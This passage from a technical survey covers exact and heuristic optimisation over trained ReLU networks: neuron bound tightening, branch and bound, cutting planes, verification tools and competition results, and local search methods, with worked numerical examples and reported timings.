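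The upper line is the one already given. For the lower line, h ≥ α·a is valid for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, using the same α for h1 and h2 makes the inputs cancel and gives the exact lower bound of −0.5. With α = 1 for h1 and α = 0 for h2, the bound is the smallest value of x1 − x2 − 0.5, which is −1.5. This bound is still valid but worse than the one from interval arithmetic.

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compares two versions of this method. CROWN sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. Since every α in the range is valid, α-CROWN can stop at any time and still return a correct bound.

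### A linear program for each neuron

A more computationally intensive method maximises a neuron's pre-activation subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers to get U, then minimises it to get L. These bounds are valid because the relaxation excludes no permitted input. The method must work from the first layer to the last, because the constraints for each layer contain that layer's bounds. The problems within a layer are independent and can run in parallel.

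In the running example, the linear program gives the exact range for the third neuron. Sosnin and Tsay explain that, in general, it gives the same bounds as α-CROWN with fully optimised slopes. Narrower bounds require either a stronger encoding, such as the partition form, or binary variables.

A network with 500 neurons needs 1,000 linear programs, and those for later layers are larger because they include all the layers before them. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the computation scales badly for deep and large networks.

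### A MILP for each neuron

If the activation variables remain binary, the same two problems give the exact range of the pre-activation. Fischetti and Jo do this layer by layer. For each neuron, they remove the rest of its layer and all later layers from the model, then solve one MILP for the largest positive part of the pre-activation and another for the largest negative part. The exact bounds found for early layers make the MILPs for later layers easier to solve, but the last of these MILPs can still be almost as hard as the original problem.

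A time limit on the solver caps the computation time, and the bounds remain valid as long as they come from the solver's proven bound rather than its incumbent. Suppose the solver is maximising a pre-activation and runs out of time with an incumbent of 0.3 and a proven bound of 0.8. The true maximum lies between them, so U = 0.8 is safe, whereas U = 0.3 might exclude permitted inputs. Badilla and colleagues also set a time limit and use the proven bound, falling back on their one-limit-per-layer rule in the rare cases where the solver has not proven one.

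In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) allowed 30 seconds per problem, because many bounds hardly improved after that. They also made each MILP smaller by including only the few layers just before the neuron. The known bounds on the first of these layers replace the network's input set. Leaving out earlier layers can only widen the computed bounds, so they remain valid.

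The number of layers included greatly affects how many neurons can be stabilised. On one difficult network, including two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while including three stabilised almost as many as including the whole network up to that point.

### Stable neurons

Tighter bounds sometimes show that a neuron is stable, meaning it is always active or always inactive, so it needs no activation variable. Plate and colleagues note that if every neuron in a layer is stable, one can merge the layer into the next by multiplying their weights.

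Suppose that in the running example each input may differ from 0.5 by at most 0.2. The first two pre-activations then lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic puts the third between −0.5 and 0.3, so the third neuron might be active. Linear programming gives a tighter bound. It shows that h1 + h2 is at most 0.4, so the third pre-activation is at most −0.1 and the neuron is always inactive. Since h1 and h2 affect only this neuron, all three binary variables can be removed, and the problem becomes maximising −x1. The maximum is −0.3, as in the earlier table of limits on the change.

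Zhao and colleagues stop work on a neuron as soon as they know it is stable, because the exact maximum or minimum no longer matters. They can stop maximising once the proven upper bound falls to zero, and stop minimising once the proven lower bound rises above zero.

They counted unstable neurons in 85 handwritten-digit problems from an annual verification competition. The networks had about 756 ReLUs on average. Interval arithmetic left 634 of them unstable, CROWN left 302, α-CROWN left 269, and their own MILP method left 102.

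### Bounds that use conditions on the output

The methods so far work forwards from the inputs. Restricting the output can also narrow the bounds on earlier neurons. If the running example requires h3 ≥ 0.2, the third pre-activation must be at least 0.2, so the third neuron is always active and z3 = 1. Adding the output condition to each neuron's linear program or MILP accounts for such effects automatically, but the bounds are then valid only for questions that include the same condition.

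In *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) developed this approach for surrogates embedded in larger problems, where other constraints often limit the outputs. One test was an oil production problem in which ten networks modelled the flow of mixed fluids through pipes. With bound tightening, the solver found a solution and proved it was optimal, whereas without it the solver found no valid solution within the practical time limit.

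### Fischetti and Jo's timings

The first detailed timings come from Fischetti and Jo's 2017 paper. They timed their search for the smallest adversarial change to a digit image on five small networks. For each network, they ran the solver 100 times with its own bounds and 100 times with tightened bounds from the layer-by-layer MILPs. They used CPLEX 12.7 on a four-core notebook and limited each run to 300 seconds. The table gives results with the solver's own bounds first and with the tightened bounds second. Nodes are the subproblems the solver examined.

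| Neurons in each hidden layer | Solved (%) | Mean nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100 → 100 | 1,903 → 552 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97 → 100 | 77,878 → 11,851 | 48.2 → 7.5 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64 → 100 | 228,632 → 20,309 | 158.5 → 12.1 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24 → 98 | 282,694 → 68,563 | 263.0 → 43.9 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7 → 67 | 193,725 → 76,714 | 290.9 → 171.1 |

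On the fifth network, the average remaining gap also fell from 71.8% to 11.4%. The mean times probably understate the speed-up on the larger networks, because unfinished runs count as 300 seconds and most of those runs used the solver's own bounds.

However, the times do not include computing the bounds, for which Fischetti and Jo allowed up to five minutes per bound. They computed the bounds once per network and saved them for use with every image. They could do this because they did not limit how far each pixel could change, so the input set was always the full range of pixel values. If the input set is a small neighbourhood of one image, each image needs new bounds, though these will be narrower.

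### When tightening repays its cost

Badilla and colleagues trained 96 networks to recognise digits and computed bounds with both linear programs and MILPs, allowing up to an hour per bound. The two sets of bounds were very similar, but the relative difference between them grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear program's bound was twice the exact one.

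Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds to search for adversarial examples. On shallow networks, even the single limit per layer worked about as well as the other bounds. On the deepest networks, the MILP bounds gave the best results. They recommend linear programs in general, but for deep networks they suggest using the crude rule in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the last layers. They ran only ten instances per configuration, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. Their comparison also left out the time spent computing the bounds.

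Sosnin and Tsay reported both times. They tested 100 controllers, each a network with six layers of ten neurons, and asked how far the controlled system could move in a given direction within four time steps. The four steps link four copies of the network into one much deeper problem. Each run was limited to one hour.

| Method | Time for bounds (s) | Time for the final MILP (s) | Solved out of 100 |
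|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, partition form with four parts | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILPs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

For a single question, the partition form has the lowest total time, at 357 seconds, while the MILPs take longer than interval arithmetic. But describing the region that the system can reach requires asking the same question in several directions, and the same bounds can be reused for each. From the fourth direction on, the MILPs have the lowest total time. Fewer directions may be enough, because the times for the final MILP cover only the problems that every method solved, which leaves out the hardest ones, where narrow bounds probably help most.

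With one layer of 60 neurons instead of six layers of ten, every method solved all 100 problems. Ordinary linear programs had the lowest total time, at 47 seconds, compared with 63 for interval arithmetic and 439 for MILPs.

Parallel computing also makes MILP bounds more attractive. In the digit problems studied by Zhao and colleagues, computing the bounds took 90 seconds on average and solving the final MILP took 65. With CROWN bounds, the same steps took 4 and 346 seconds. Within a 20-minute limit, MILP bounds settled 80 of the 85 problems and CROWN bounds settled 62. But the researchers used 512 processor threads to work on a whole layer at once, and computing the same MILP bounds on an ordinary computer could take hours. When they allowed only a short total time, the faster bounding methods settled more problems.

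Plate and colleagues thought MILP bounds would take too much computation and tested only bounds from linear programs. They trained 1,080 surrogates of three standard test functions, with up to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and gave Gurobi 300 seconds to minimise the output of each. Tightening roughly halved the distance between L and U and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Where the solver finished with both sets of bounds, the tighter ones cut the time by 43% on average. But the number of networks solved rose only from 911 to 912. This is a much smaller gain than Fischetti and Jo's, perhaps because Plate and colleagues used weaker bounds and a newer solver.

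They also tried rescaling the networks. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's output unchanged. A good choice of c for each neuron reduced the distance between L and U to 39% of its original size, but cut solving time by only 6%. The small gain makes sense, because rescaling multiplies a, h, L and U by the same number and so leaves the relaxation equally tight. Smaller constants help the solver only if they are small relative to the values the neuron actually takes.

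## Solving to a proven optimum

Once the constraints and neuron bounds are in place, the MILP solver searches by branch and bound. It splits the problem into smaller subproblems and discards those that cannot contain a better input than the best one found so far (the incumbent).

### Branch and bound on the example

The solver first solves the linear relaxation of the whole problem. In the running example with interval bounds, this gives a limit of 1.5, where x1 = 0 and z3 = 0.5. If the incumbent is (1, 0), with a value of 0, the gap is 1.5. Since z3 must be 0 or 1, the solver branches on it, creating one subproblem for each value, and solves the relaxation of each.

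- With z3 = 0, h3 must be 0 and the objective is −x1, so the limit is 0. The incumbent already has this value, and the solver discards the subproblem.
- With z3 = 1, h3 equals h1 + h2 − 0.5. The relaxation keeps h1 + h2 at or below 1, so h3 is at most 0.5 and the limit is 1.

The proven bound is now 1. To improve the incumbent, the solver can take the input from a relaxed solution and run it through the network. With z3 = 1, every input with x1 = 0 reaches the relaxed limit, so the solver may return any of them. If it returns (0, 1), the network's true value is 1, which matches the bound and proves the input optimal. If it returns (0, 0.5), the true value is 0, and the solver has to branch again, perhaps on z1. Setting z1 = 1 lowers the limit to 0, while setting z1 = 0 leaves it at 1. In the second case only (0, 1) reaches the limit, so the solver finds the best input.

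The order of branching matters. If the solver had started with z1, the limits would have been 0.75 for z1 = 1 and 1.5 for z1 = 0, and the proven bound would not have fallen. Solvers therefore try to estimate which variable will lower the limits most.

Some questions don't require the exact maximum. To check whether class j can overtake class i, the solver can stop as soon as the incumbent is above zero or the proven bound is below zero.

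### What the hardness proof covers

Verifying a network means deciding whether any permitted input gives an output in a specified set. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, credit a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues with proving that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method for all such questions would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Finding the maximum is at least as hard as verification, because the maximum immediately shows whether the output can reach a given value.

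One of these famous problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made by turning 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

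A network of this size can represent a formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For an input p, the expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. For the clause above, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero, so the problem can be hard even with a single hidden layer.

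This describes the worst case, which requires many inputs. The earlier formula for linear regions gives at most 301 regions for a layer of 24 neurons with two inputs, so almost none of the layer's 2²⁴ on/off patterns occur.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove a related result for Benders decomposition. There, a master problem generates a candidate activation pattern and a linear program checks whether any input produces it. If none does, the method identifies a group of conflicting neuron settings and excludes every pattern that contains them. These groups are small when the network has few inputs, because Helly's theorem implies that if a collection of half-spaces in d dimensions has no common point, some d + 1 of them have none.

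For a fixed number of layers and inputs, the number of rounds therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the network. But for L layers and d inputs, the exponent is (L + 1)d + 1, which makes the guarantee useless for a 784-pixel image. The result also doesn't limit how long each round takes.

### Tighter constraints for one neuron

The upper limits in the plain encoding depend on a neuron's pre-activation but not on the inputs that produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that this makes the relaxation looser than necessary, using the neuron h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) with inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows h = 0.25 with z = 0.5. The tightest possible linear relaxation allows only h = 0 there, because (1, 0) is a corner of the input set and so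 is not an average of other permitted inputs.

Their remedy is a family of inequalities, one for each subset I of the neuron's inputs. Let wi be the weight of input xi and b the bias. Of the two limits on xi, let li be the one that makes wi·xi smallest and ui the one that makes it largest. The inequality is:

h ≤ Σ(i in I) wi(xi − li(1 − z)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) wi·ui)z

When z = 1, the right-hand side is the pre-activation with the inputs outside I contributing their maximum. When z = 0, it is a sum of nonnegative terms, so the inequality is valid in both cases. If I contains every input, the inequality becomes h ≤ a − L(1 − z), and if I is empty, it becomes h ≤ U·z. The plain encoding already includes both of these. In the example, choosing only x2 gives h ≤ x2 − 0.5z, which forces h to be 0 at (1, 0).

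A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, far too many to write down, but the solver needs only those that its current relaxed solution violates. It can find the most violated one in one pass through the inputs. For each input, it compares wi(xi − li(1 − z)) with wi·ui·z and puts the input in I if the first number is smaller, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The solver then adds the resulting inequality, called a cut, solves the relaxation again and repeats.

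In the running example, these inequalities close the gap without any branching, even with interval bounds. They include h1 ≤ x1, h2 ≤ 1 − x1 and h3 ≤ h1 + 0.5·z3. The plain encoding already contains h3 ≤ h1 + h2 − 0.5·z3. Adding the two limits on h3 gives 2·h3 ≤ h1 + (h1 + h2). Since h1 ≤ x1 and the first two inequalities sum to h1 + h2 ≤ 1, 2·h3 − x1 is at most 1. The relaxation's limit therefore falls from 1.5 to 1, the true maximum.

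Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers. For each of 100 images, they tried to find the largest amount by which a chosen wrong class's score could exceed the correct one's when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They also tested an "extended" encoding, which is equally tight but gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs. They limited Gurobi to 30 minutes per problem.

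| Method | Mean time (s) | Mean remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding, no cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% |
| Plain encoding, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.03% |
| Extended encoding | 890 | 1.26% |
| Plain encoding with the new cuts | 174 | 0.53% |

With its own cuts, Gurobi failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems. The new cuts made it about seven times faster on average, and the true speedup is probably larger because unfinished runs count as only 30 minutes.

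On a larger classifier, they compared only the proven bounds before branching. The new cuts lowered the average bound from 302 to 255 in about 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts reached 247, but took more than 10 minutes. Gurobi could not solve even the linear relaxation of the extended encoding within the time limit. The bound must fall below zero to prove that an image is safe, so none of these methods came close to a proof.

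### The partition form

The extended encoding is tighter than the plain encoding but also larger. The partition form, which Tsay and colleagues introduced in 2021, lies between them in both respects. It divides a neuron's inputs into groups and gives each group's share of the weighted sum its own variable.

Let gk be the weighted sum of the inputs in group k, with lower and upper limits Lk and Uk. The encoding splits gk into pk, which carries the value when the neuron is active, and qk, which carries it when the neuron is inactive:

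- gk = pk + qk for every group
- Lk·z ≤ pk ≤ Uk·z for every group
- Lk(1 − z) ≤ qk ≤ Uk(1 − z) for every group
- h = p1 + p2 + … + b·z, and h ≥ 0
- q1 + q2 + … + b(1 − z) ≤ 0

When z = 1, every qk is zero and h equals the pre-activation. When z = 0, every pk is zero, so h = 0, and the last line requires the pre-activation to be zero or negative. The relaxation is as tight as the plain encoding when there is a single group, and as tight as the full family of inequalities from Anderson and colleagues when each input has its own group.

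Using a few groups gives part of the benefit with far fewer extra variables. For a neuron with 784 inputs, four groups add only a few variables instead of hundreds. In Sosnin and Tsay's controller tests, computing the neuron bounds with four groups let the solver finish more problems than the plain encoding did.

### Relations between neurons

Even the tightest constraints for single neurons do not capture relations between neurons. In the running example, the first two pre-activations are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so h1 − h2 always equals x1 − x2. At (0.5, 0.5) this difference is zero, but the single-neuron constraints allow h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.

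Constraints that involve several neurons can exclude such points, but computing them for a whole network takes a long time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a method that computes them for only a few neurons. It chooses these neurons with rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to branch, since both tasks involve finding the neurons whose relaxation is too loose. Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. The modified verifier solved 49% more problems than the standard version and took 17% less time.

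### Using fewer binary variables

Each unstable neuron normally needs one binary variable. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that about half of these variables are unnecessary in the last hidden layer when one computes both the minimum and the maximum of an output.

They write ReLU(a) as (a + |a|)/2 and look at the sign of the absolute value's coefficient. The binary variable is unnecessary if the coefficient is positive when minimising, as in the earlier example of minimising 2·h3 − x1, or negative when maximising. Each neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems.

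The saving doesn't extend directly to earlier layers, where the absolute values appear in constraints instead of the objective. Xu and colleagues prove that no general method can remove more of the variables unless P = NP. But when neuron bounds are computed layer by layer, each layer in turn is the last in the model, so the same trick works for every layer. The resulting tighter bounds also stabilise more neurons in later layers.

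The new encoding alone reduced running time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. The complete method, LayerABS, reduced the share of problems that timed out by up to 22% compared with MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, and by up to 40% compared with β-CROWN. These are the best results from several tests, so typical gains were smaller.

### Reusing an earlier search

Users often need to solve many similar problems, such as the same problem with a slightly larger limit on how far each pixel may change. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a solver can save time by reusing its search tree and cuts from an earlier problem.

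Reusing an old search tree works best when only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change. The solution of each relaxation in the tree then gives a formula for a valid bound under the new constants, so the solver starts with a proven bound. If the permitted change becomes smaller, all the old bounds remain valid, though they may be loose. If it becomes larger, the solver may have to reopen discarded subproblems. A new network changes the coefficients, so the old bounds may be wrong, though the solver may still be able to use the tree to choose where to branch.

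Neuron bounds appear as coefficients of the activation variables, so recomputing them for each question makes the relaxation tighter but leaves less of the old search to reuse.

Bosman and colleagues found that reuse significantly reduced running time in most cases and solved some problems that the solver could not finish from scratch. The gains extended to new images and modified networks. But they used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that they do not consider state of the art for this task, so it is unclear how much reuse would speed up a leading verifier.

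### Verifiers built for neural networks

General MILP solvers treat a network like any other set of constraints, whereas specialised verifiers use its layered structure. The best known verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound like MILP solvers, but replaces most of the linear programs with the linear bound propagation described in the previous section. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

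The method must account for each split. If a branch assumes that a neuron is active, its pre-activation a is at least zero, and so is β·a for any β ≥ 0. An upper limit on the sum of the objective and β·a is therefore also an upper limit on the objective on that branch. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid limit, just as any permitted slope does in α-CROWN. β-CROWN adjusts the multiplier for each split by gradient steps to make the limit as low as possible.

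The two approaches overlap. The α,β-CROWN verifier also adds cuts, and for smaller networks it can pass Gurobi a MILP that uses the neuron bounds the verifier has computed. A general solver is still the natural choice when the network is one part of a larger problem with other integer variables, such as a production plan, or when the user wants the exact optimum.

Specialised tools have also restricted the questions that users can ask. In one set of competition problems, researchers wanted to compare a network's output with a linear function of its input. The standard file format did not allow this, so they had to add a connection that copied the input into the output. A version of the format released in 2026 supports linear constraints and questions about several networks at once.

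### Finding a maximum with yes/no questions

Many verifiers can only check yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the output can reach a value t. Bisection finds the maximum by repeating this check with different values of t. Each check halves the interval that contains the maximum, so reducing an interval of length 10 to less than 0.01 takes 10 checks, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

In the running example, the maximum lies between 0 and 3. The verifier first finds that the objective cannot reach 1.5. It then finds that the objective can reach 0.75 and returns an input such as (0, 0.9), whose value is 0.8. The maximum must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1.5. A "yes" can narrow the interval by more than half, because the returned input's value may exceed the tested threshold.

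The same procedure finds the smallest change that fools a classifier, by testing whether a change of a given size is enough. However, Bosman and colleagues note that running times become very long near the size at which the result changes, and bisection moves towards that size.

Strong and colleagues also point out that each query repeats much of the work of earlier ones, so they built optimisation into the verifier itself. Marabou already searches by fixing neurons as active or inactive and solving a linear problem at each step. For a yes/no question, it can stop at the first input that meets the conditions. Their extension, MarabouOpt, instead uses branch and bound to search the activation patterns for the best value.

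MarabouOpt was faster than bisection. It did better than MIPVerify on some problems and worse on others.

### What the leading tools can solve

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the clearest picture of what verifiers can currently do. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions and Vibecheck settled 3,108.

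Vibecheck was a new entry from Stony Brook University. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines bound propagation and branching on a graphics processor with MILP solving.

Branching matters much more for proofs than for finding counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample by gradient steps, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. It settled 1,551 questions, almost half of the total. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

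The table gives, for five of the benchmarks, the share of questions that the best tool settled. Average time limits ranged from 30 seconds to about 17 minutes per question.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
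| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Classifying digits and small photos (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Classifying photos into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The road-image networks are the largest in the table, but the solver can vary only five inputs. The networks for aircraft parts have hundreds of inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them vary in the robustness questions. The percentages also depend on how the organisers chose the questions. For the 100-class photo set, they removed images that CROWN could verify without branching, so these classifiers look harder to verify than they are on average.

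Methods for verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, have become much faster. When researchers first verified these networks, a question took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. One team trained six image classifiers to withstand small changes, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 5% of the runs timed out, but the rate reached 14% for one of the wider networks. The team then built a competition benchmark of 60 questions, 18 of which had timed out. The best tool settled 38.

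### Why language models remain out of reach

Two of the competition's benchmarks come closer to language models, but only after large simplifications. One uses vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of attention layers as language models. These transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

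The other benchmark uses sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, but the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden neurons. The proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence, so a new rewording could fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model.

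As explained earlier, no MILP represents a full language model's attention layers exactly. Some verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, can branch on curved functions, but even the competition's small transformers are difficult for them. Language models have billions of parameters and apply the same layers to every token (the unit of text they process), so each neuron appears in the optimisation problem once per token.

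The input is also a series of choices from a long list rather than a small change to some numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing a 20-token prompt takes a million binary variables, before encoding the model's first layer. A reply adds further copies of the network, because the model produces one token at a time and feeds each back in as input. Finally, the user would have to express the property being tested, such as whether a reply is harmful, as constraints on the model's outputs, and for most properties like this nobody knows how.

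## Networks too large for an exact solution

When a network is too large for the solver to finish, the user can search it less thoroughly or replace it with one that is easier to optimise. A search without a proven bound returns an input and the network's actual output for it. This shows that the output can be at least that extreme, but does not rule out a more extreme one. With an easier network, the solver can finish and prove its answer, but the proof does not apply to a larger network already in use.

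### Searching the regions around a point

Finding the best input within one linear region takes a single linear program. The user chooses an input, runs the network to see which neurons are active, and fixes the activation variables to match. The remaining constraints keep the input inside the region. *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) first describes a method that repeats this for many random inputs and keeps the best result.

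With enough samples, this method almost certainly finds the maximum. If the region containing the best input fills a share p of the input set, the probability that N random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. In the running example, that region is a triangle filling one eighth of the square, so 20 samples all miss it with a probability of about 7%. For a real network, p is unknown, and it may be tiny when the network has hundreds of inputs. Perakis and Tsiourvas estimate how many samples are needed by fitting a probability distribution to the values found so far. This estimate does not prove that the maximum has been found, because the samples may all miss a small region with a much higher value.

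Their second method also searches the neighbouring regions. The best input in a region usually lies on a border, where at least one neuron's pre-activation is zero. The method works as follows:

1. Solve the linear program for the region around a random input.
2. If the result is far below the best value so far, return to step 1.
3. Find the neurons whose pre-activation is zero at the current point. Free their activation variables and keep the others fixed.
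4. Solve the resulting small MILP, which covers every region touching the current point.
5. If the value has improved, repeat from step 3. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Gradient ascent from (0.3, 0.4) stopped at (0, 0.4), with a value of 0. From the same start, the linear program maximises −x1 and might return (0, 0.5), also with a value of 0. The third pre-activation is zero there, so the method frees z3, and the small MILP finds the true maximum at (0, 1). But the linear program could equally have returned (0, 0.4), which has the same value, and the search would have stopped there because no pre-activation is zero.

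The search around a point ends only when no touching region contains a better input, so it ends at a local optimum. Perakis and Tsiourvas tested the search on networks with one or two layers of 100 neurons, allowing each method one hour. With one layer, it matched or slightly beat the best MILP encoding. With two layers and 1,000 inputs, it reached a value of 7.50, compared with 6.18 for random sampling and 5.97 for a MILP with Fischetti and Jo's bounds.

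### Walking with linear programs

The small MILPs become slow as networks get wider. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, replace them with linear programs:

1. Find the best input in the current region.
2. If it is no better than the current input, stop.
3. Otherwise, continue slightly past it in the same direction, into the next region. If this would leave the input set, choose a neighbouring region at random.
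4. Repeat from step 1.

Stepping past the border puts the new input inside a single region, so it is clear which activation variables to fix. A large step can jump over a small region, but if the step is very small, rounding errors can leave the input on the border and end the walk too early.

The walks start from solutions of the linear relaxation, which tend to lie in promising parts of the input set. To get more starting points, the method forces one neuron at a time into the opposite state and solves the relaxation again. It works through the network layer by layer, so the starting points fall in different regions.

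Tong and colleagues tested 90 networks with up to 1,000 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons, again with a limit of one hour. The walk's result was at least 1% better than the small-MILP method's on 64% of the networks and at least 1% worse on 12%. Compared with Gurobi on the full MILP, it was at least 1% better on 55% and at least 1% worse on 12%. The walk did better mainly because it is faster. With 100 inputs and one layer of 500 neurons, it reached 80 local optima in an hour, while the small-MILP method reached about four.

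### Gradient steps with restarts

Even a linear program per step becomes expensive in very large networks. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, return to gradient ascent and change it to suit piecewise linear functions. The basic step is:

x ← P(x + γ∇f(x))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the objective, γ is the learning rate, and P moves the result to the nearest permitted input. If each input has its own range, P replaces any value outside its range with the nearest limit. For other linear constraints, computing P requires solving a small quadratic program.

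A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region, so it does not shrink towards zero near a local optimum as it would in a smooth problem. The method therefore counts steps that bring little improvement. After a set number of these, it adds random noise to the best input so far and restarts from there. If ascent has stopped at (0, 0.4) in the running example, noise that makes x2 exceed x1 by more than 0.5 activates h3, and the search can then climb to (0, 1).

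A second version also adjusts the step length to the size of the regions. Suppose adding the full gradient to the input would change neuron i's pre-activation from gi to gi + Δi. The neuron switches on or off when the input has moved by −gi/Δi times the gradient. The smallest nonnegative ratio over all neurons, u, indicates how far away the next region is. The method takes a step of length u or γ‖∇f‖, whichever is larger, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient.

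This matters most in deep networks, where gradients can become very small. The border of the current region is u‖∇f‖ away, so if the gradient has length 0.01, a step of length u is 100 times the distance to the border. Ordinary gradient steps would be tiny unless the learning rate were very large.

Tong and colleagues compared both versions with basic gradient ascent and the linear-program walk. They used 36 network shapes, with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer. They generated 20 networks of each shape and ran every method on each network for two hours.

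The gradient methods with restarts did better as the networks grew. The linear-program walk led in the three groups with the smallest depth and width, and improved relative to the others when given more time. Adjusting the step length made no difference with 10 inputs but clearly helped with 100 or more. It gave worse results with two layers and the best results with six or eight.

The two hours do not include the time spent choosing the learning rate and restart settings. Tong and colleagues tried 45 combinations of these settings on each of five other networks, for five minutes per run, which adds up to almost 19 hours for each shape and gradient method. The linear-program walk did not need this step.

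All these networks had random, untrained weights. Earlier researchers also used such networks, and Tong and colleagues argue that random functions make the results more representative. But training changes the weights, and therefore the gradients and the regions. With random weights between −1 and 1, gradients tend to shrink from layer to layer. The adjusted steps address this shrinkage, so they may help less in trained networks whose gradients do not shrink. The true maxima are also unknown for most of the networks tested, so the comparison shows which method did best but not how close it came to the maximum.

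The 2024 study also gives some evidence for the linear-program walk on a trained network, a digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons and 97% accuracy. For each of 50 images, the walk and Gurobi had an hour to maximise a wrong class's lead over the predicted class, with a limit on the total change to the pixels. The walk beat Gurobi by at least 1% on 68% of the images, and Gurobi beat the walk by at least 1% on 30%. On 10% of the images, only the walk found a change that fooled the classifier. If the walk finds no such change, one may still exist.

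### Difference-of-convex methods

Another local method uses the fact that every ReLU network is the difference of two convex functions. If a neuron's pre-activation is P − Q, with P and Q both convex, its output is:

ReLU(P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q

This is again a difference of convex functions, because the larger of two convex functions is convex. Weighted sums of such differences also have this form, since a negative weight only swaps the roles of P and Q. Applying the rule layer by layer therefore puts the whole objective in the form P − Q.

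To maximise P − Q, each round of the method replaces P with its tangent at the current input and maximises the tangent minus Q. For a ReLU network with linear constraints on the input, this is a linear program without binary variables. The tangent equals P at the current input and never exceeds P elsewhere, so P − Q cannot fall from one round to the next.

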